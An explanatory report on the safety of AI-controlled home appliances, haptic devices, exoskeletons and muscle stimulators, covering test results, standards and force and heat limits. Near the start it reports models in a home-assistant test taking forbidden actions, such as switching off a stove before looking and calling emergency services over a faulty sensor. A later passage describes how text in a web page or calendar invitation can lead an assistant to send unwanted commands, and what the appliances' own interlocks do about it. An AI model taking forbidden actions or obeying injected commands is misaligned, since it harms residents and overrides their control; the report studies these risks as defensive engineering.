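Astra, the best of the six models, passed 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs and scored 61.9 percent with the five task groups weighted equally. Across all models, 122 runs failed. In 42 of them, the model did something the task forbade, such as shutting off the water because of a spilled watering can, and in 16 it left out a required intervention. Astra switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before taking any picture, both when the pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking. In the cooking case, it identified the cook about 15 seconds later.

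These shutdowns are less foolish than the score suggests, given the threshold calculation for stoves, but the models had time to look first. Three of them took a picture before every such shutdown, and their median delays were about 17 to 25 seconds. Astra also called emergency services for a faulty smoke sensor, which is a worse mistake because it can send an ambulance or fire engine to a false alarm.

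The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B had the opposite weakness. It took no forbidden action in the main runs, but across all its tests in that house it made only one of 20 required emergency calls and never shut off a real leak. In ten other homes, it did take forbidden actions in 15 runs, and it turned off a cooking resident's stove in seven of the eight homes with that task.

The simulated clock stopped while a model was computing its response. When ElMallah and colleagues replayed the runs with the computing time included, one result changed because a slow model let a leak pass its 60-litre limit, which takes 90 seconds at 40 litres a minute. The replay kept every action the same, so it doesn't show how a model would have responded as the scene worsened. In HAZARD, an earlier simulator, GPT-4 did worse on average than a fixed set of rules once researchers let fires and floods spread while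 the model was computing.

### What an appliance requires before it starts

Appliance makers have mostly avoided relying on the assistant's judgement. Home Connect's *Remote start* describes four levels of permission for the Bosch and Siemens group's appliances. Coffee machines, fridges and cooker hoods can be started remotely once the owner has paired them with the app. For an oven, someone must press its Remote Start button each time, and opening the door after the first 15 minutes cancels the permission. Washers, dishwashers and dryers lose permission whenever the door opens, and hobs cannot be started remotely. Home Connect's reasons include the risks of children getting past the child lock and pets being trapped inside a machine.

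Pressing the button shows that a person was at the appliance and could have looked inside. An LG range manual, *Remote Start*, has the user open the oven to make sure it is empty, close the door and turn the knob to Remote Start within 30 seconds. Samsung also has the user tap a control on the range after closing the door, and withdraws permission for remote control when the door opens or cooking ends. Electrolux's *Why does my oven keep asking to confirm remote connection?* gives another reason to withdraw permission when the door opens: nobody elsewhere should be able to override a person who is cooking.

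The US standard for electric ranges, UL 858, is less strict about doors. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice (SUN)* (2018) describes a November 2017 revision that requires the user to enable remote operation at the appliance but then allows repeated use, even if someone has opened the door. The revision appears to replace an earlier rule that opening the door cancelled a remote start. For ranges that keep remote operation on, the manual must warn owners not to store flammable materials in the oven. A warning is weak protection if someone keeps a pizza box there, so the makers' door rule is a better default. Some Home Connect appliances also let the owner enable remote start permanently, which removes the same check.

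UL 858 prohibits remote operation of anything that normally needs a person present, such as a cooktop or grilling with the door open, but allows remote cancelling. The rule for cooktops is not universal, as LG's developer page *Cooktop* lists the burner level as a value that programs can change on some models. The new edition of the international standard for ovens and cooktops (IEC, 2024) adds requirements for remote operation of ovens and remote regulation of induction cooktops.

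Door locks need a different arrangement because the person asking is often outside and cannot press anything indoors. Speech alone is poor proof of identity, since a stranger can shout through a letterbox. A reasonable default is to lock on a spoken request but unlock only after confirmation on a resident's phone or with a code. Assistants also need to lock the house after the resident leaves, which no model did in HomeLoop.

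### When the assistant is misled

Text from outside the home, such as a web page or calendar invitation, can cause an assistant that reads it to send commands nobody wanted. If an oven requires a button press to permit remote operation, such a command cannot turn it on until someone presses the button, because the oven's controller checks for the press regardless of why the command was sent. Software can read this permission but cannot grant it. LG's page marks the permission as read-only, and in the forum thread *Home Connect (Bosch) Integration help*, an owner who tried to switch it on through software got an error message.

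Other limits inside the appliance work the same way. Under UL 858, network commands may not override a temperature limiter or a door interlock, and users may upload cooking programs but may not reprogram protective functions. A cooktop described in Zephyr's *How can we help?* shuts off an element if the pan exceeds 500 °F (260 °C).

These limits do not prevent harm from commands the appliance is meant to accept. A lock cannot detect that a confirmed request came from a deceived resident, and an oven left in permanent remote mode will start for anyone who controls the assistant. A simple heater on a smart plug has no network permission to check, so the restriction has to be on the plug.

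The defaults in this table apply until an adult in the household changes them. "Unsure" includes a missing reading, a lost connection and an unanswered question.

| Device | Worst plausible injury | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oven | Fire from something left inside; burns to a child | Start only after a button press at the oven; opening the door cancels permission; remote "off" always works | Someone has had a chance to look inside |
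| Cooktop | Fatal kitchen fire | Remote "off" only | A cold burner hurts nobody, and a camera may miss a towel |
| Portable heater on a smart plug | Fatal fire from bedding or curtains | No remote start; switch off when unsure | The plug cannot detect what is touching the heater |
| Central heating | Hypothermia or overheating, especially in a baby or frail adult | Hold about 18 °C when unsure | Both "off" and full power can injure |
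| Door lock | Death in a fire behind a locked door; assault by an intruder | Inside handle always works; remote unlocking needs a phone or code | People can leave without the network, and a stranger's voice is not enough |
| Washer or dryer | Death of a child trapped inside | Button press after the door closes; opening the door cancels permission | A child may climb in after the last check |
| Motorised blind or shutter | Trapped fingers; a blocked escape window | Stop on resistance; open escape shutters when smoke is detected | A late blind is harmless, but a closed exit is not |
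| Garage door | Child crushed under the door | Close only with a working obstruction sensor; stop and reverse on contact | The person giving the command may not see the doorway |
| Robot vacuum | Fall on the stairs | Run only at agreed times; stay paused after a person pauses it | The person may have seen someone in its path |

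## Limits on the force and heat a haptic device applies

A haptic device has to press on its user to work, so it cannot stop as soon as it meets resistance, as a motorised blind can. Its designer needs to know how hard it may press on each part of the body. The best-developed figures come from factories, where some robots work beside people without a cage between them.

### Force limits for each part of the body

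ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets a maximum force for each of 12 body regions and a maximum pressure for 29 points within them. The limit for sustained pressing is 65 newtons (N) on the face, 140 N on the hand and 220 N on the thigh. For comparison, holding up a 1 kg bag takes about 10 N. Most limits double for impacts shorter than half a second because tissue tolerates a brief load better. This increase does not apply to the head, which robots should avoid touching wherever practicable.

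A device has to meet both the force limit and the pressure limit. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so a sharp corner can exceed the pressure limit with a small force. When pressure is the tighter limit, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, 2026). A handle that touches the skin over 2 cm² may then move twice as fast as one that touches it over 1 cm².

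ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots, includes the same limits in its Annex M. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 revision also stopped calling robots themselves "collaborative" and uses the term only for applications. An application is the robot together with its tool, task and surroundings, so an arm that offers the user a foam ball needs a new assessment if someone replaces the ball with a metal bracket. BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition, has a separate clause on verifying the body limits. Testers do this with force-measuring equipment.

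The standard does not cover haptic devices at home. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which deals with the robot itself, excludes consumer products, healthcare robots and aids for people with physical impairments. Part 2 excludes places open to the public (ISO, 2025). The maker of a haptic glove can use the standard's figures, but the committee chose them for factory workers.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

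An impact can be over before a controller reacts, so the controller has to limit the speed beforehand. ISO/TS 15066 converts a force limit into a speed limit by treating the collision as two masses with a spring between them. Let *m*<sub>R</sub> be the robot mass involved in the impact, *m*<sub>H</sub> the mass of the body part, *v* their speed of approach, and *k* the stiffness of the body part in newtons per metre of compression. Zanella and colleagues derive the limit as follows, with the body part initially at rest.

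1. Before contact, the robot has kinetic energy ½*m*<sub>R</sub>*v*².
2. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. Total momentum stays constant, so that speed is *m*<sub>R</sub>*v*/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>).
3. By then the kinetic energy has fallen by ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub>/(*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>) is the reduced mass.
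4. The spring now holds that energy. A spring pushing with contact force *F* stores *F*²/(2*k*).

Setting the two energies equal gives

½*μv*² = *F*²/(2*k*), and so *v* = *F*/√(*μk*).

When *F* is the limit for the body region, *v* is the fastest permitted approach speed. For the hand and fingers, ISO/TS 15066 gives an impact limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a mass of 0.6 kg. Suppose a robot arm has 8 kg of moving parts and holds a 1 kg object for the user to touch. The specification counts half the moving mass plus the load, so *m*<sub>R</sub> is 5 kg and *μ* is about 0.54 kg. The speed limit is therefore 280/√(0.54 × 75,000), or about 1.4 m/s, which is roughly walking pace.

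The table applies the same calculation to other regions, using the specification's values.

| Body region | Impact force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed limit for this robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 280 N | 75,000 N/m | 0.6 kg | 1.4 m/s |
| Forearm | 320 N | 40,000 N/m | 2 kg | 1.3 m/s |
| Thigh | 440 N | 50,000 N/m | 75 kg | 0.91 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25,000 N/m | 40 kg | 0.84 m/s |
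| Lower leg | 260 N | 60,000 N/m | 75 kg | 0.49 m/s |

A standing person's leg can't swing out of the way, so the specification treats it as having the whole body's weight behind it. The robot arm has to stay below 0.49 m/s if it could hit any of these regions. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most controllers of this kind slow the robot even when nobody is near, though some relax the limit as people get farther away.

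A hand resting on a table can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues treat a trapped body part as having infinite mass, which makes *μ* equal to *m*<sub>R</sub> and lowers the hand's speed limit from 1.4 to 0.46 m/s. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 doesn't include this case. Using the lower force limit for sustained contact, without changing the masses, would give 0.70 m/s, which is still too fast for a trapped hand.

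The estimate of the robot's mass is also rough. Experiments cited by Zanella and colleagues found that it was often too high, which slows the robot needlessly, but too low in some arm positions, which lets the robot hit too hard. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains that the specification's formula also assumes the two bodies don't bounce apart when they collide. They often do, but only after the force has peaked, so the bounce doesn't affect the limit.

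### Whose pain set the limits

Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the force and pressure at which slow pressing began to hurt, at 29 points on the body in 100 healthy adults. The limits therefore mark the onset of pain, which in a healthy adult comes well before injury. The higher limits for impacts are based on other evidence, because the Mainz tests used only slow pressing. ISO/TS 15066 describes its data as restricted and open to revision, and Zanella and colleagues cite newer studies that measured pain in impacts.

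The Mainz study included no children or patients, yet children play with haptic controllers and stroke survivors train with exoskeletons. A force that is only uncomfortable for a healthy adult may injure someone with brittle bones or thin skin. Someone with a numb arm may not pull away because they feel no pain. There is no established factor for adjusting the limits for these groups, so a cautious default would start far below the limits and let a clinician raise the force for a particular patient.

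Another gap is the effect of repeated presses. The Mainz tests measured when a single press starts to hurt, but a haptic glove may press the same fingertip thousands of times in an hour.

### Heat limits depend on time and material

Time matters even more for heat. ISO 13732-1, a standard on burns from hot surfaces, gives the following thresholds for contact with healthy adult skin.

| Contact time | Bare metal | Glass or ceramic | Plastic or wood |
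|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 51 °C | 56 °C | 60 °C |
| 10 minutes | 48 °C | 48 °C | 48 °C |
| 8 hours or longer | 43 °C | 43 °C | 43 °C |

For a one-second touch, the threshold for bare metal is about 65 to 70 °C. Material matters in short contacts because metal delivers its heat to the skin faster. When two thick objects touch, the surface between them first settles at a temperature of

*T* = (*e*<sub>s</sub>*T*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>o</sub>*T*<sub>o</sub>)/(*e*<sub>s</sub> + *e*<sub>o</sub>),

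where *T*<sub>s</sub> and *T*<sub>o</sub> are the starting temperatures of the skin and the object, and *e* is thermal effusivity, a measure of how readily a material gives up or takes in heat. In standard units, *e* is roughly 1,200 for skin, 24,000 for aluminium and 600 for plastic. If the skin is at 33 °C and the object at 60 °C, the surface reaches about 59 °C with aluminium but only 42 °C with plastic. Over several minutes the skin warms up either way, so the thresholds converge. A plastic heating pad loses its advantage sooner, because the heater keeps replacing the heat that the skin absorbs.

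A maximum temperature alone is therefore not enough. A glove that imitates a hot cup at 48 °C reaches the burn threshold after ten minutes and is well past it after an hour. If an AI model chooses the temperature scene by scene, each choice may be harmless while the total exposure causes a burn. A fixed program should add up the exposure and lower the permitted temperature as time passes. For a device worn all day, a simpler default is to never exceed 43 °C. Either way, the heater needs its own cut-out in case the switch that controls it sticks on.

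### Why a device can push harder than intended

A device can exceed a force limit even when every command looks reasonable. The usual example is a virtual wall, a boundary that a motorised handle creates by pushing back when the user's hand crosses it. The program imitates a spring, so the handle pushes harder the further the hand moves past the boundary.

A simulated spring can return more energy than the hand put into it, which a real spring never does. The program reads the hand's position at intervals and holds the force constant until the next reading, so the force always lags slightly behind the hand's movement. It is too weak while the hand presses in and too strong while the hand moves back out. The hand therefore leaves the spring with more energy than it brought, and if it returns, the next bounce can be harder. The user may feel a buzz or a violent kick.

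Engineers prevent this by making the device passive, meaning it never gives out more energy than it has received. If *f* is the force with which the device resists the user and *v* is the speed of the user's push, the user supplies energy at the rate *fv*. In a passive device that starts with no stored energy, the running total of *fv* over time never falls below zero.

Colgate and Schenkel, in *Passivity of a Class of Sampled-Data Systems* (1997), worked out when a virtual wall is passive. The condition is

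*b* > *KT*/2 + |*B*|,

where *b* is the physical damping of the device (the friction-like resistance in its mechanism, in N·s/m), *K* is the stiffness of the virtual wall in N/m, *T* is the time between readings in seconds, and *B* is any damping that the program adds to the wall. The *KT*/2 term comes from the delay. A force held for a time *T* is on average *T*/2 out of date, which has the same effect as removing *KT*/2 of damping. Simulated damping depends on delayed readings too, so it can't stand in for real friction, and it raises the amount the device needs.

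If a device has physical damping *b* = 0.5 N·s/m and no simulated damping, a virtual wall is passive only if its stiffness *K* is below 2*b*/*T*, where *T* is the time between updates. With an update every millisecond, *K* must be below 1,000 N/m, and a finger pressing with 5 N sinks 5 mm into the wall at that limit. With an update every 10 ms, the limit is 100 N/m and the finger sinks 5 cm, so a virtual tabletop feels soft.

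This is a good reason to keep a slow AI model out of the force calculation. The model can set the wall's position and feel, while a small fixed program computes the force a thousand times a second. Colgate and Schenkel's condition is conservative, because a firm grip adds damping and many devices stay stable beyond the limit, but a user can loosen their grip at any moment.

A passive haptic device still needs a maximum force and speed, because it can store the energy of a long, slow push and release it all at once.

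### Keeping an account of the energy

Colgate and Schenkel's condition covers the worst case in advance, which makes virtual objects softer than they usually need to be. Hannaford and Ryu, in *Time-Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Interfaces* (2002), instead measured the energy while the device was running and intervened only when it gave out too much. Their method repeats these steps at every update:

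1. Read the speed *v* and compute the force *f* that the virtual object should exert.
2. Add *fvT*, the energy received during this interval, to a running total *E*. This part is the passivity observer.
3. If *E* is zero or more, send the force to the motor unchanged.
4. If *E* is negative, compute an extra damping *α* = −*E*/(*Tv*²) and send *f* + *αv* instead. This part, the passivity controller, absorbs exactly the missing energy and brings *E* back to zero.

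Suppose the total is 0.0002 joules (J) below zero, the update interval is 1 ms and the hand moves at 0.1 m/s. Then *α* is 20 N·s/m and the extra force is 2 N. At 0.01 m/s, absorbing the same energy would take 20 N. The correction could jolt the user when the hand is nearly still, so it needs a cap. Any remaining deficit carries over to the next update.

A large running total can also delay the observer's reaction. If the user spends a minute squeezing virtual foam, *E* might rise to 1 J. A badly simulated wall could then return all of it before the observer reacted, although the earlier impact limit for the hand corresponds to only about 0.5 J. Capping *E* prevents this.

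### Learned exoskeleton controllers

Some exoskeletons now use neural networks to choose how hard to push, and a fixed program around the network can keep the same kind of energy account. *ATP* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) describes such a system for the arm. Its network drives the muscles of a simulated arm to copy the wearer's movements, and the simulation gives the torque (turning force) that each joint needs. The raw torques contain sharp spikes, so another program smooths them, limits their size and rate of change, and adjusts them when the interaction looks abnormal. When a wearer suddenly reversed direction, as if the arm had hit something, the assistance dropped.

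The final stage uses virtual "energy tanks". Energy the device absorbs fills a tank up to a cap, and energy it is about to give out drains the tank. As the tank runs low, the controller fades out the part of its command that would add energy. In simulation, the same controller without tanks gave out energy in every cycle of a repeated movement.

The real exoskeleton can produce more than 48 N·m of torque, and the typical torque error at its three powered joints was 0.14 to 0.27 N·m. When five able-bodied people wore it, the activity of their main working muscles was 45 to 64 percent lower than without it when they held a position, and 33 to 48 percent lower when they moved. Their triceps worked harder when they lowered their arms, because the exoskeleton's elbow joint turned too slowly and they pushed against it.

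Once a tank is empty, full assistance returns only after the wearer puts energy back by moving the joint. The able-bodied testers could do this, but patients with very weak arms, who need the device most, might not be able to. Chen and colleagues leave a guaranteed minimum level of assistance to future work.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control*, restrict the network differently. Their elbow exoskeleton takes a written instruction such as "lift a heavy box" along with the joint's recent movement, and the network chooses a target position and a stiffness. Raising the stiffness while the arm is away from its target adds energy, as if someone had swapped a stretched spring for a stronger one. If the arm is 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) off target, a sudden rise of 50 N·m per radian adds 1 J. The controller therefore lets stiffness *K*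 fall at once but limits its rise to

d*K*/d*t* ≤ 2(*D*/*M*)*K*,

where *D* is the damping and *M* the inertia that the controller imitates. The rule prevents sudden jumps, but it sets no maximum. If *D*/*M* were 5 per second, the stiffness could still double in 0.07 seconds.

In a 10-minute test of lifting and carrying 10 kg boxes, which appears to have involved one person, energy use fell by 10.9 percent, from 250.2 to 223.0 kJ. The person also moved fewer boxes, 64 instead of 67, so the saving per box was about 7 percent. A larger weakness is that the safety proof assumes no outside torque acts on the exoskeleton, when in practice the wearer pushes against it all the time.

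*Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later controller from the same group that addresses this. Its stability analysis allows for outside forces that stay within a bound. The controller's network also generates several predictions of the wearer's next movement. If the predictions diverge, the exoskeleton becomes softer and lets the wearer lead. That is a sensible default for an arm, but a leg exoskeleton that softened mid-step could let its wearer fall.

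### Contact the user cannot see coming

Some virtual reality (VR) systems have a robot carry real objects to wherever the user is about to touch a virtual one. Unlike someone wearing an exoskeleton, who knows where it is, the user can't see the robot because the headset replaces their view of the room. *Safety for mobile encountered-type haptic devices in large-scale virtual reality* (Mortezapoor, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) studies CoboDeck, a wheeled robot with an arm that can reach 3 m/s. Under factory rules, it would have to stop or move very slowly whenever a person is near, so it would often arrive too late for the user to touch it.

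If the robot weighs 150 kg and hits a standing person's lower leg, the speed formula uses a reduced mass of 50 kg and gives a limit of only 0.15 m/s. The team added a bumper with 5 cm of foam over switches that trigger an emergency stop. Even ideal foam, pushing back with a constant 260 N over its full depth, would absorb just 13 J, which raises the limit to about 0.7 m/s. A user who walks into the parked robot at 1.2 m/s exceeds that limit, so the robot has to keep out of the user's way.

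The robot has three behaviours. In "Chase", it follows the user at a distance of 2 to 5 metres, outside the direct walking path. In "Escape", it drives to one of 19 possible positions around it when the user comes within about 2 metres. If that fails, or if any part of the robot comes within 0.8 metres of the user, "Inform" shows the robot in the virtual scene so that the user can stop. The team tested combinations of these behaviours in simulation, always including Chase, with a virtual user who made 100 requests to touch something.

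| Added behaviours | Collisions | Time within 1 metre | Time under warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 119.8 s | 0 s |
| Escape | 8 | 1.8 s | 0 s |
| Inform | 0 | 0.4 s | 539.7 s |
| Escape and Inform | 0 | 0 s | 17.5 s |

Together, Escape and Inform prevented every collision with few interruptions, and the robot still delivered the object in 96 of 100 cases. It also avoided collisions when the team added errors of up to 1 metre to its tracking data. But the simulated user always stopped within a second of a warning and then stood still. A real person might step backwards in surprise or fail to understand the warning. The simulated wheels also never slipped, though the real ones sometimes do, and the study left out the movements of the robot's arm. Mortezapoor and colleagues therefore plan tests with a mannequin before any with people, and keep a human overseer with a remote stop button.

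A system without a robot could use objects already in the room. *How AI Enables Haptic Virtual Reality in Everyday Environments* (Zenner, Sakha and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to find household objects that feel like virtual ones. In the paper's example, a broomstick stands in for a paint roller. A safety filter rejects a knife and a drinking glass before the system compares the remaining objects. The team has not built or tested the filter.

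Recognising a knife is easier than judging whether a mug is empty or a chair will hold the user's weight, and Zenner and colleagues note that the system has to make those judgements too. They suggest a warm cup as a stand-in for an overheated machine part, but an ordinary camera cannot distinguish a cup at 40 °C from one at 70 °C. They also suggest combining objects, such as a tripod and a plastic bottle, but a bottle that is harmless on a shelf can fly off when someone swings the tripod.

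As with household devices, an approved list is safer than a list of prohibitions. The model would offer only objects it has identified as blunt, sturdy and unheated, and would ask the user to pick each one up before putting on the headset. The system would need to repeat the check whenever an object moved, since someone else in the house could put a full mug where the empty one had been.

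## AI that moves the user's muscles with electricity

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) moves a limb using the wearer's own muscles, whereas an exoskeleton pushes the limb from outside and its controller can limit the force at the motor. In EMS, electrodes on the skin send short pulses of current into the nerves that control a muscle, and the muscle contracts whether or not the wearer intends it to. Clinicians have used EMS since the 1960s to help people grasp, stand and walk after a stroke or spinal cord injury. Researchers have connected it to AI models that choose which muscles to contract.

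### How a pulse becomes a movement

Amplitude and pulse width are two of the three settings that determine the strength of a contraction, according to *Functional electrical stimulation therapy for restoration of motor function* (Marquez-Chin and Popovic, 2020). Amplitude is the size of the current, usually 2 to 120 milliamps (mA) through the skin. Pulse width is how long each pulse lasts, and a longer pulse can produce the same response with less current. Raising the intensity makes the contraction stronger, but the current may also reach neighbouring muscles and move the wrong finger.

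Frequency is the number of pulses per second. A single pulse produces a twitch. If the next pulse arrives before the muscle relaxes, the forces add up. Above about 16 to 20 pulses per second, the twitches merge into a fairly steady pull, though smooth movement often needs about 40 pulses per second. Higher frequencies make the muscle pull harder but tire it sooner.

The same settings can move one person's hand and hurt another's, so the device needs to be calibrated for each user. A clinician shifts the electrodes by a few centimetres until the right movement appears, then raises the current in small steps to find the level at which the person first feels something, the level at which the muscle first contracts and the most the person can tolerate. In *Modeling Perceived Force of Electrical Muscle Stimulation to Improve User's Recall* (Guruvugari, Nith and Lopes, 2026), a study of 12 people,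 the strongest comfortable grip averaged about 4.3 kg of force, with a standard deviation of 1.5 kg.

Calibration makes electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) painless, but the user can still learn the wrong force from it. When Guruvugari and colleagues asked participants to repeat a grip that EMS had just produced, the participants squeezed a median of 19 percent too hard. At the lightest grip, 0.5 kg, the median error was 80 percent. Someone who learned from EMS how hard to press on thin glass could break it.

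### Who should not use it

The FDA's *Guidance Document for Powered Muscle Stimulator 510(k)s* (1999), which the agency still lists as final, rules out stimulation for people with demand pacemakers, which pace the heart only when its own rhythm falters. It also warns against passing current across the chest, which can disturb the heart's rhythm, or over the neck or mouth, which can cause a throat spasm that closes the airway. The guidance advises caution for people with heart disease, epilepsy, recent surgery or skin without normal feeling, and notes that nobody has established that stimulation is safe in pregnancy.

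The FDA page *Electronic Muscle Stimulators* lists reports of shocks, burns, bruising and interference with pacemakers. Some injuries needed hospital treatment, but the page gives no injury rate.

Advice on who should avoid electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) depends partly on who is supervising. *Revised contraindications for the use of non-medical WB-electromyostimulation* (von Stengel, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2024) lists who should avoid commercial whole-body EMS training in Germany. It relaxes the ban on people with diabetes or cancer but keeps it for people with arterial disease or neurological disorders, including epilepsy. Yet clinicians routinely use EMS on stroke patients. Evidence on implanted heart devices is also more reassuring than a flat ban suggests. *Physiological Basis of Skeletal Muscle Electrical Stimulation in Heart Failure* describes a review that found no interference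 with implanted defibrillators when the electrodes were on the thighs, but still recommended checking each patient first.

An AI assistant at home cannot see a pacemaker or a numb patch of skin, so it should stay off until a qualified person has screened the user and approved the electrode positions.

The FDA guidance also says that nobody should use a portable stimulator while driving, operating machinery or doing anything else in which an involuntary contraction could cause injury. A device that only runs a fixed exercise programme can meet this rule with a printed warning, because its user has no reason to run it during those activities. People will ask a general assistant that controls a stimulator for help with whatever they are doing, so it has to recognise when the activity is dangerous and refuse to stimulate their muscles.

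### From a spoken request to a contraction

The most fully documented system of this kind comes from the University of Chicago. Ho, Nith and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Muscle Stimulation*, built it to guide people through unfamiliar physical tasks. In one example, a traveller in Germany asks for help opening a window whose handle must point upwards before the top will tilt inwards. The system takes these steps:

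1. Camera glasses record the request and a picture of the scene. Other software adds the location and identifies which hand is holding what.
2. GPT-4.1, a language model from 2025, writes a short tutorial for the task.
3. A second call to the model turns the tutorial into movements of particular body parts, using the wearer's current pose, which a motion-sensing suit measures.
4. A third call matches each movement to entries in a library of contractions that the electrodes can produce.
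5. A program with no language model checks every contraction against a table of joint limits and the wearer's pose.

The model chooses the muscles and the movement, but the wearer's calibration sets the strength of the current. A faulty plan can therefore move the wrong arm, but it cannot raise the current above the calibrated maximum.

The last step can alter a movement as well as block it. Suppose the plan calls for a 45° wrist turn, but the wrist has only 14° left before its limit. The program turns the wrist by 14° and passes the other 31° to the elbow, the next joint towards the torso. Any part of the angle that the elbow can't cover goes to the next joint up, and so on. If the joints together can't cover the full angle, the program stops the instruction. For the German window, the model's plan called for a 180° wrist rotation, which no wrist can do, so the program also used the elbow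 and shoulder.

This protects the joints but not whatever is near the hand, because the joint table contains no information about the surroundings. A small wrist movement has become a much larger arm movement. If the palm is 30 cm from the elbow, bending the elbow by 31° moves the palm about 16 cm, enough to knock a pan off a stove.

The limits also come from published ranges for typical joints, so they may allow too much movement for someone with a frozen shoulder. Users can describe a weakness aloud, such as a weak grasp in the right hand, but the system stores the description in the model's prompt. A personal limit should go into the joint table, where the fixed program would enforce it.

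### What the defaults leave open

Ho and colleagues gave the system several defaults for starting and stopping. Most of them have a gap that matters more when the user is handling a hot pan than when they are handling a window.

| Default | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing happens until the user asks for help | The model can misread a vague request |
| The system reads out a summary of the muscles it will stimulate and waits for the user to confirm | "I will move fingers and arm" leaves out the direction and the force, and people approve prompts out of habit |
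| The user can choose full strength, a medium "nudge", or a "tactile" mode too weak to contract the muscle | At full strength, the current is the maximum set in calibration |
| Stimulation halts after 3 seconds without movement | Three seconds against hot metal can burn |
| Moving against the stimulation ends it | The user needs enough time and strength to resist |
| Saying "EMS stop" ends it, through a separate process that stays available | Speaking and recognising the words take time |

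The first gap appeared in the team's own examples. Given a picture of a bicycle's handlebars and the request "help me", the system generated instructions to brake. When the user instead asked for help getting a shoe out of the pedal, it produced the right movement. The confirmation step could catch this mistake if the read-out makes clear that the hands are about to squeeze the brakes.

A user's ability to resist electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) is a limited safeguard. In *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), 12 participants had to tap a sensor when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. In one condition, EMS moved the finger at a preset time whichever light appeared. Half the trials called for keeping still, and participants responded correctly in 50.4 percent of all trials. If they got every green light right, they kept still for only about 1 in 120 red lights.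 A slow arm movement should be easier to resist than these quick finger taps, but a person would still need time to notice the mistake first.

As with an exoskeleton, switching off isn't always safe. If the current stops suddenly, someone who needs EMS to grip with a paralysed hand will drop the hot cup they're holding, and someone who needs it to stand may fall. The current should fade out once the cup is on the table or the person is sitting down, unless the stimulation itself is causing harm.

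### Testing the instructions

Ho and colleagues tested the pipeline on 12 tasks, including opening a pill bottle, cutting vegetables and using a mitre saw. For each task, the system generated instructions from a photograph and a reconstructed pose. They scored these instructions against reference instructions written by three of the researchers, who had 23 years of EMS experience between them. The team then removed parts of the system one at a time, a method called ablation.

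The score is a weighted count of the edits needed to turn the generated instructions into the reference ones, so lower is better. Leaving out a movement adds 6 points, and including an unnecessary one adds 1. Using the wrong side of the body or the wrong joint adds 2, moving the right joint in the wrong direction adds 1, and exceeding a joint limit adds 2.

| Version | Average weighted distance | Average number of edits |
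|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 10 |
| Without the wearer's pose | 24.6 | 11 |
| Without the picture, location and detailed request | 28.4 | 12 |
| Without joint limits and other EMS knowledge | 30.8 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 with only a list of valid stimulations | 45.6 | 19 |

The full system comes about three times as close to the experts as the bare model by the weighted score, and a little under twice as close without the weights. It never matched the reference exactly, although a different set of movements can sometimes work just as well.

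The distance measures the quality of the instructions, so a low score does not mean a low risk of injury. A missing movement gets the largest penalty, although it usually just leaves a jar closed. An extra movement adds only 1 point, even though it could push a hand towards a blade. A safety score might reverse those weights and add penalties for nearby heat, sharp edges and people. In the clearest safety result, only the two versions without joint limits produced instructions that would move a joint too far. This shows that the limits worked, although a program that checks every angle against a table should achieve the same result.

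The extra steps also increased the average time to produce instructions, from 7.2 seconds for the bare model to 23.6 seconds for the full system. In that time, someone could put a kettle where the hand is about to go. The pose check uses the wearer's current position, but the plan is still based on the earlier picture. It would help to check the scene again just before the first contraction and cancel the plan if anything near the hand had moved.

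### When the stimulation is wrong on purpose

Ho and colleagues also studied how people respond to errors in the stimulation. Twelve participants, with an average age of 25, each tried six tasks. The stimulation was correct from the start for the window task, but the first attempt at each of the other five included a deliberate error. The system made participants turn a child-resistant pill cap without pushing it down, operate a magnetic sweeper in the wrong order, make meaningless elbow movements while taking a photograph, turn their neck instead of their hand, and shake the hand that wasn't holding the spray can.

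Participants succeeded in 92 percent of the 72 trials, and in 90 percent of those with errors. All 12 opened the window. In 28 percent of the trials with errors, participants worked out the task from the faulty movements. In roughly two-thirds, they asked the system to try again and received correct movements. One person never opened the pill bottle. Five others painted with the spray can but did not learn to shake it first, which the researchers counted as failures.

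These results show that people can often spot a bad instruction in a harmless task, but they are weaker evidence that people would spot one in time to prevent an injury. Some participants asked for another attempt only after the stimulation had finished and they saw that the task was not done. Someone handling a hot pan might not notice a mistake until they were burned. Other participants found reasons for meaningless movements. One decided that the elbow movements were meant to bring the camera's viewfinder to the eye, which suggests that people may trust a bad instruction if they can imagine a purpose for it.

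The study also left the main safeguards untested. Participants heard no read-out and gave no confirmation before a researcher triggered the pre-generated stimulation at full calibrated strength. None of the six tasks involved heat, traffic or a power tool. A better safety test would introduce errors that the read-out should reveal, then measure how often people stop them before any muscle moves. Researchers could run it with dummy tools and a cold stove.

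The hardware is still confined to the laboratory. Lopes, who supervised the work, says in a University of Chicago news article that people cannot yet wear it in everyday life.

### A weekend prototype with fewer checks

Much simpler hardware can also connect a model to muscles. *What if AI could move your hand?* (Min, 2026) reported that students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built Human Operator in a 48-hour hackathon. In demonstrations, the device made a user's hand wave, play piano notes and form an "OK" sign. MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator* describes the device as a way for AI to "briefly take control of your body" and names Claude as the model that interprets the camera picture and the spoken request.

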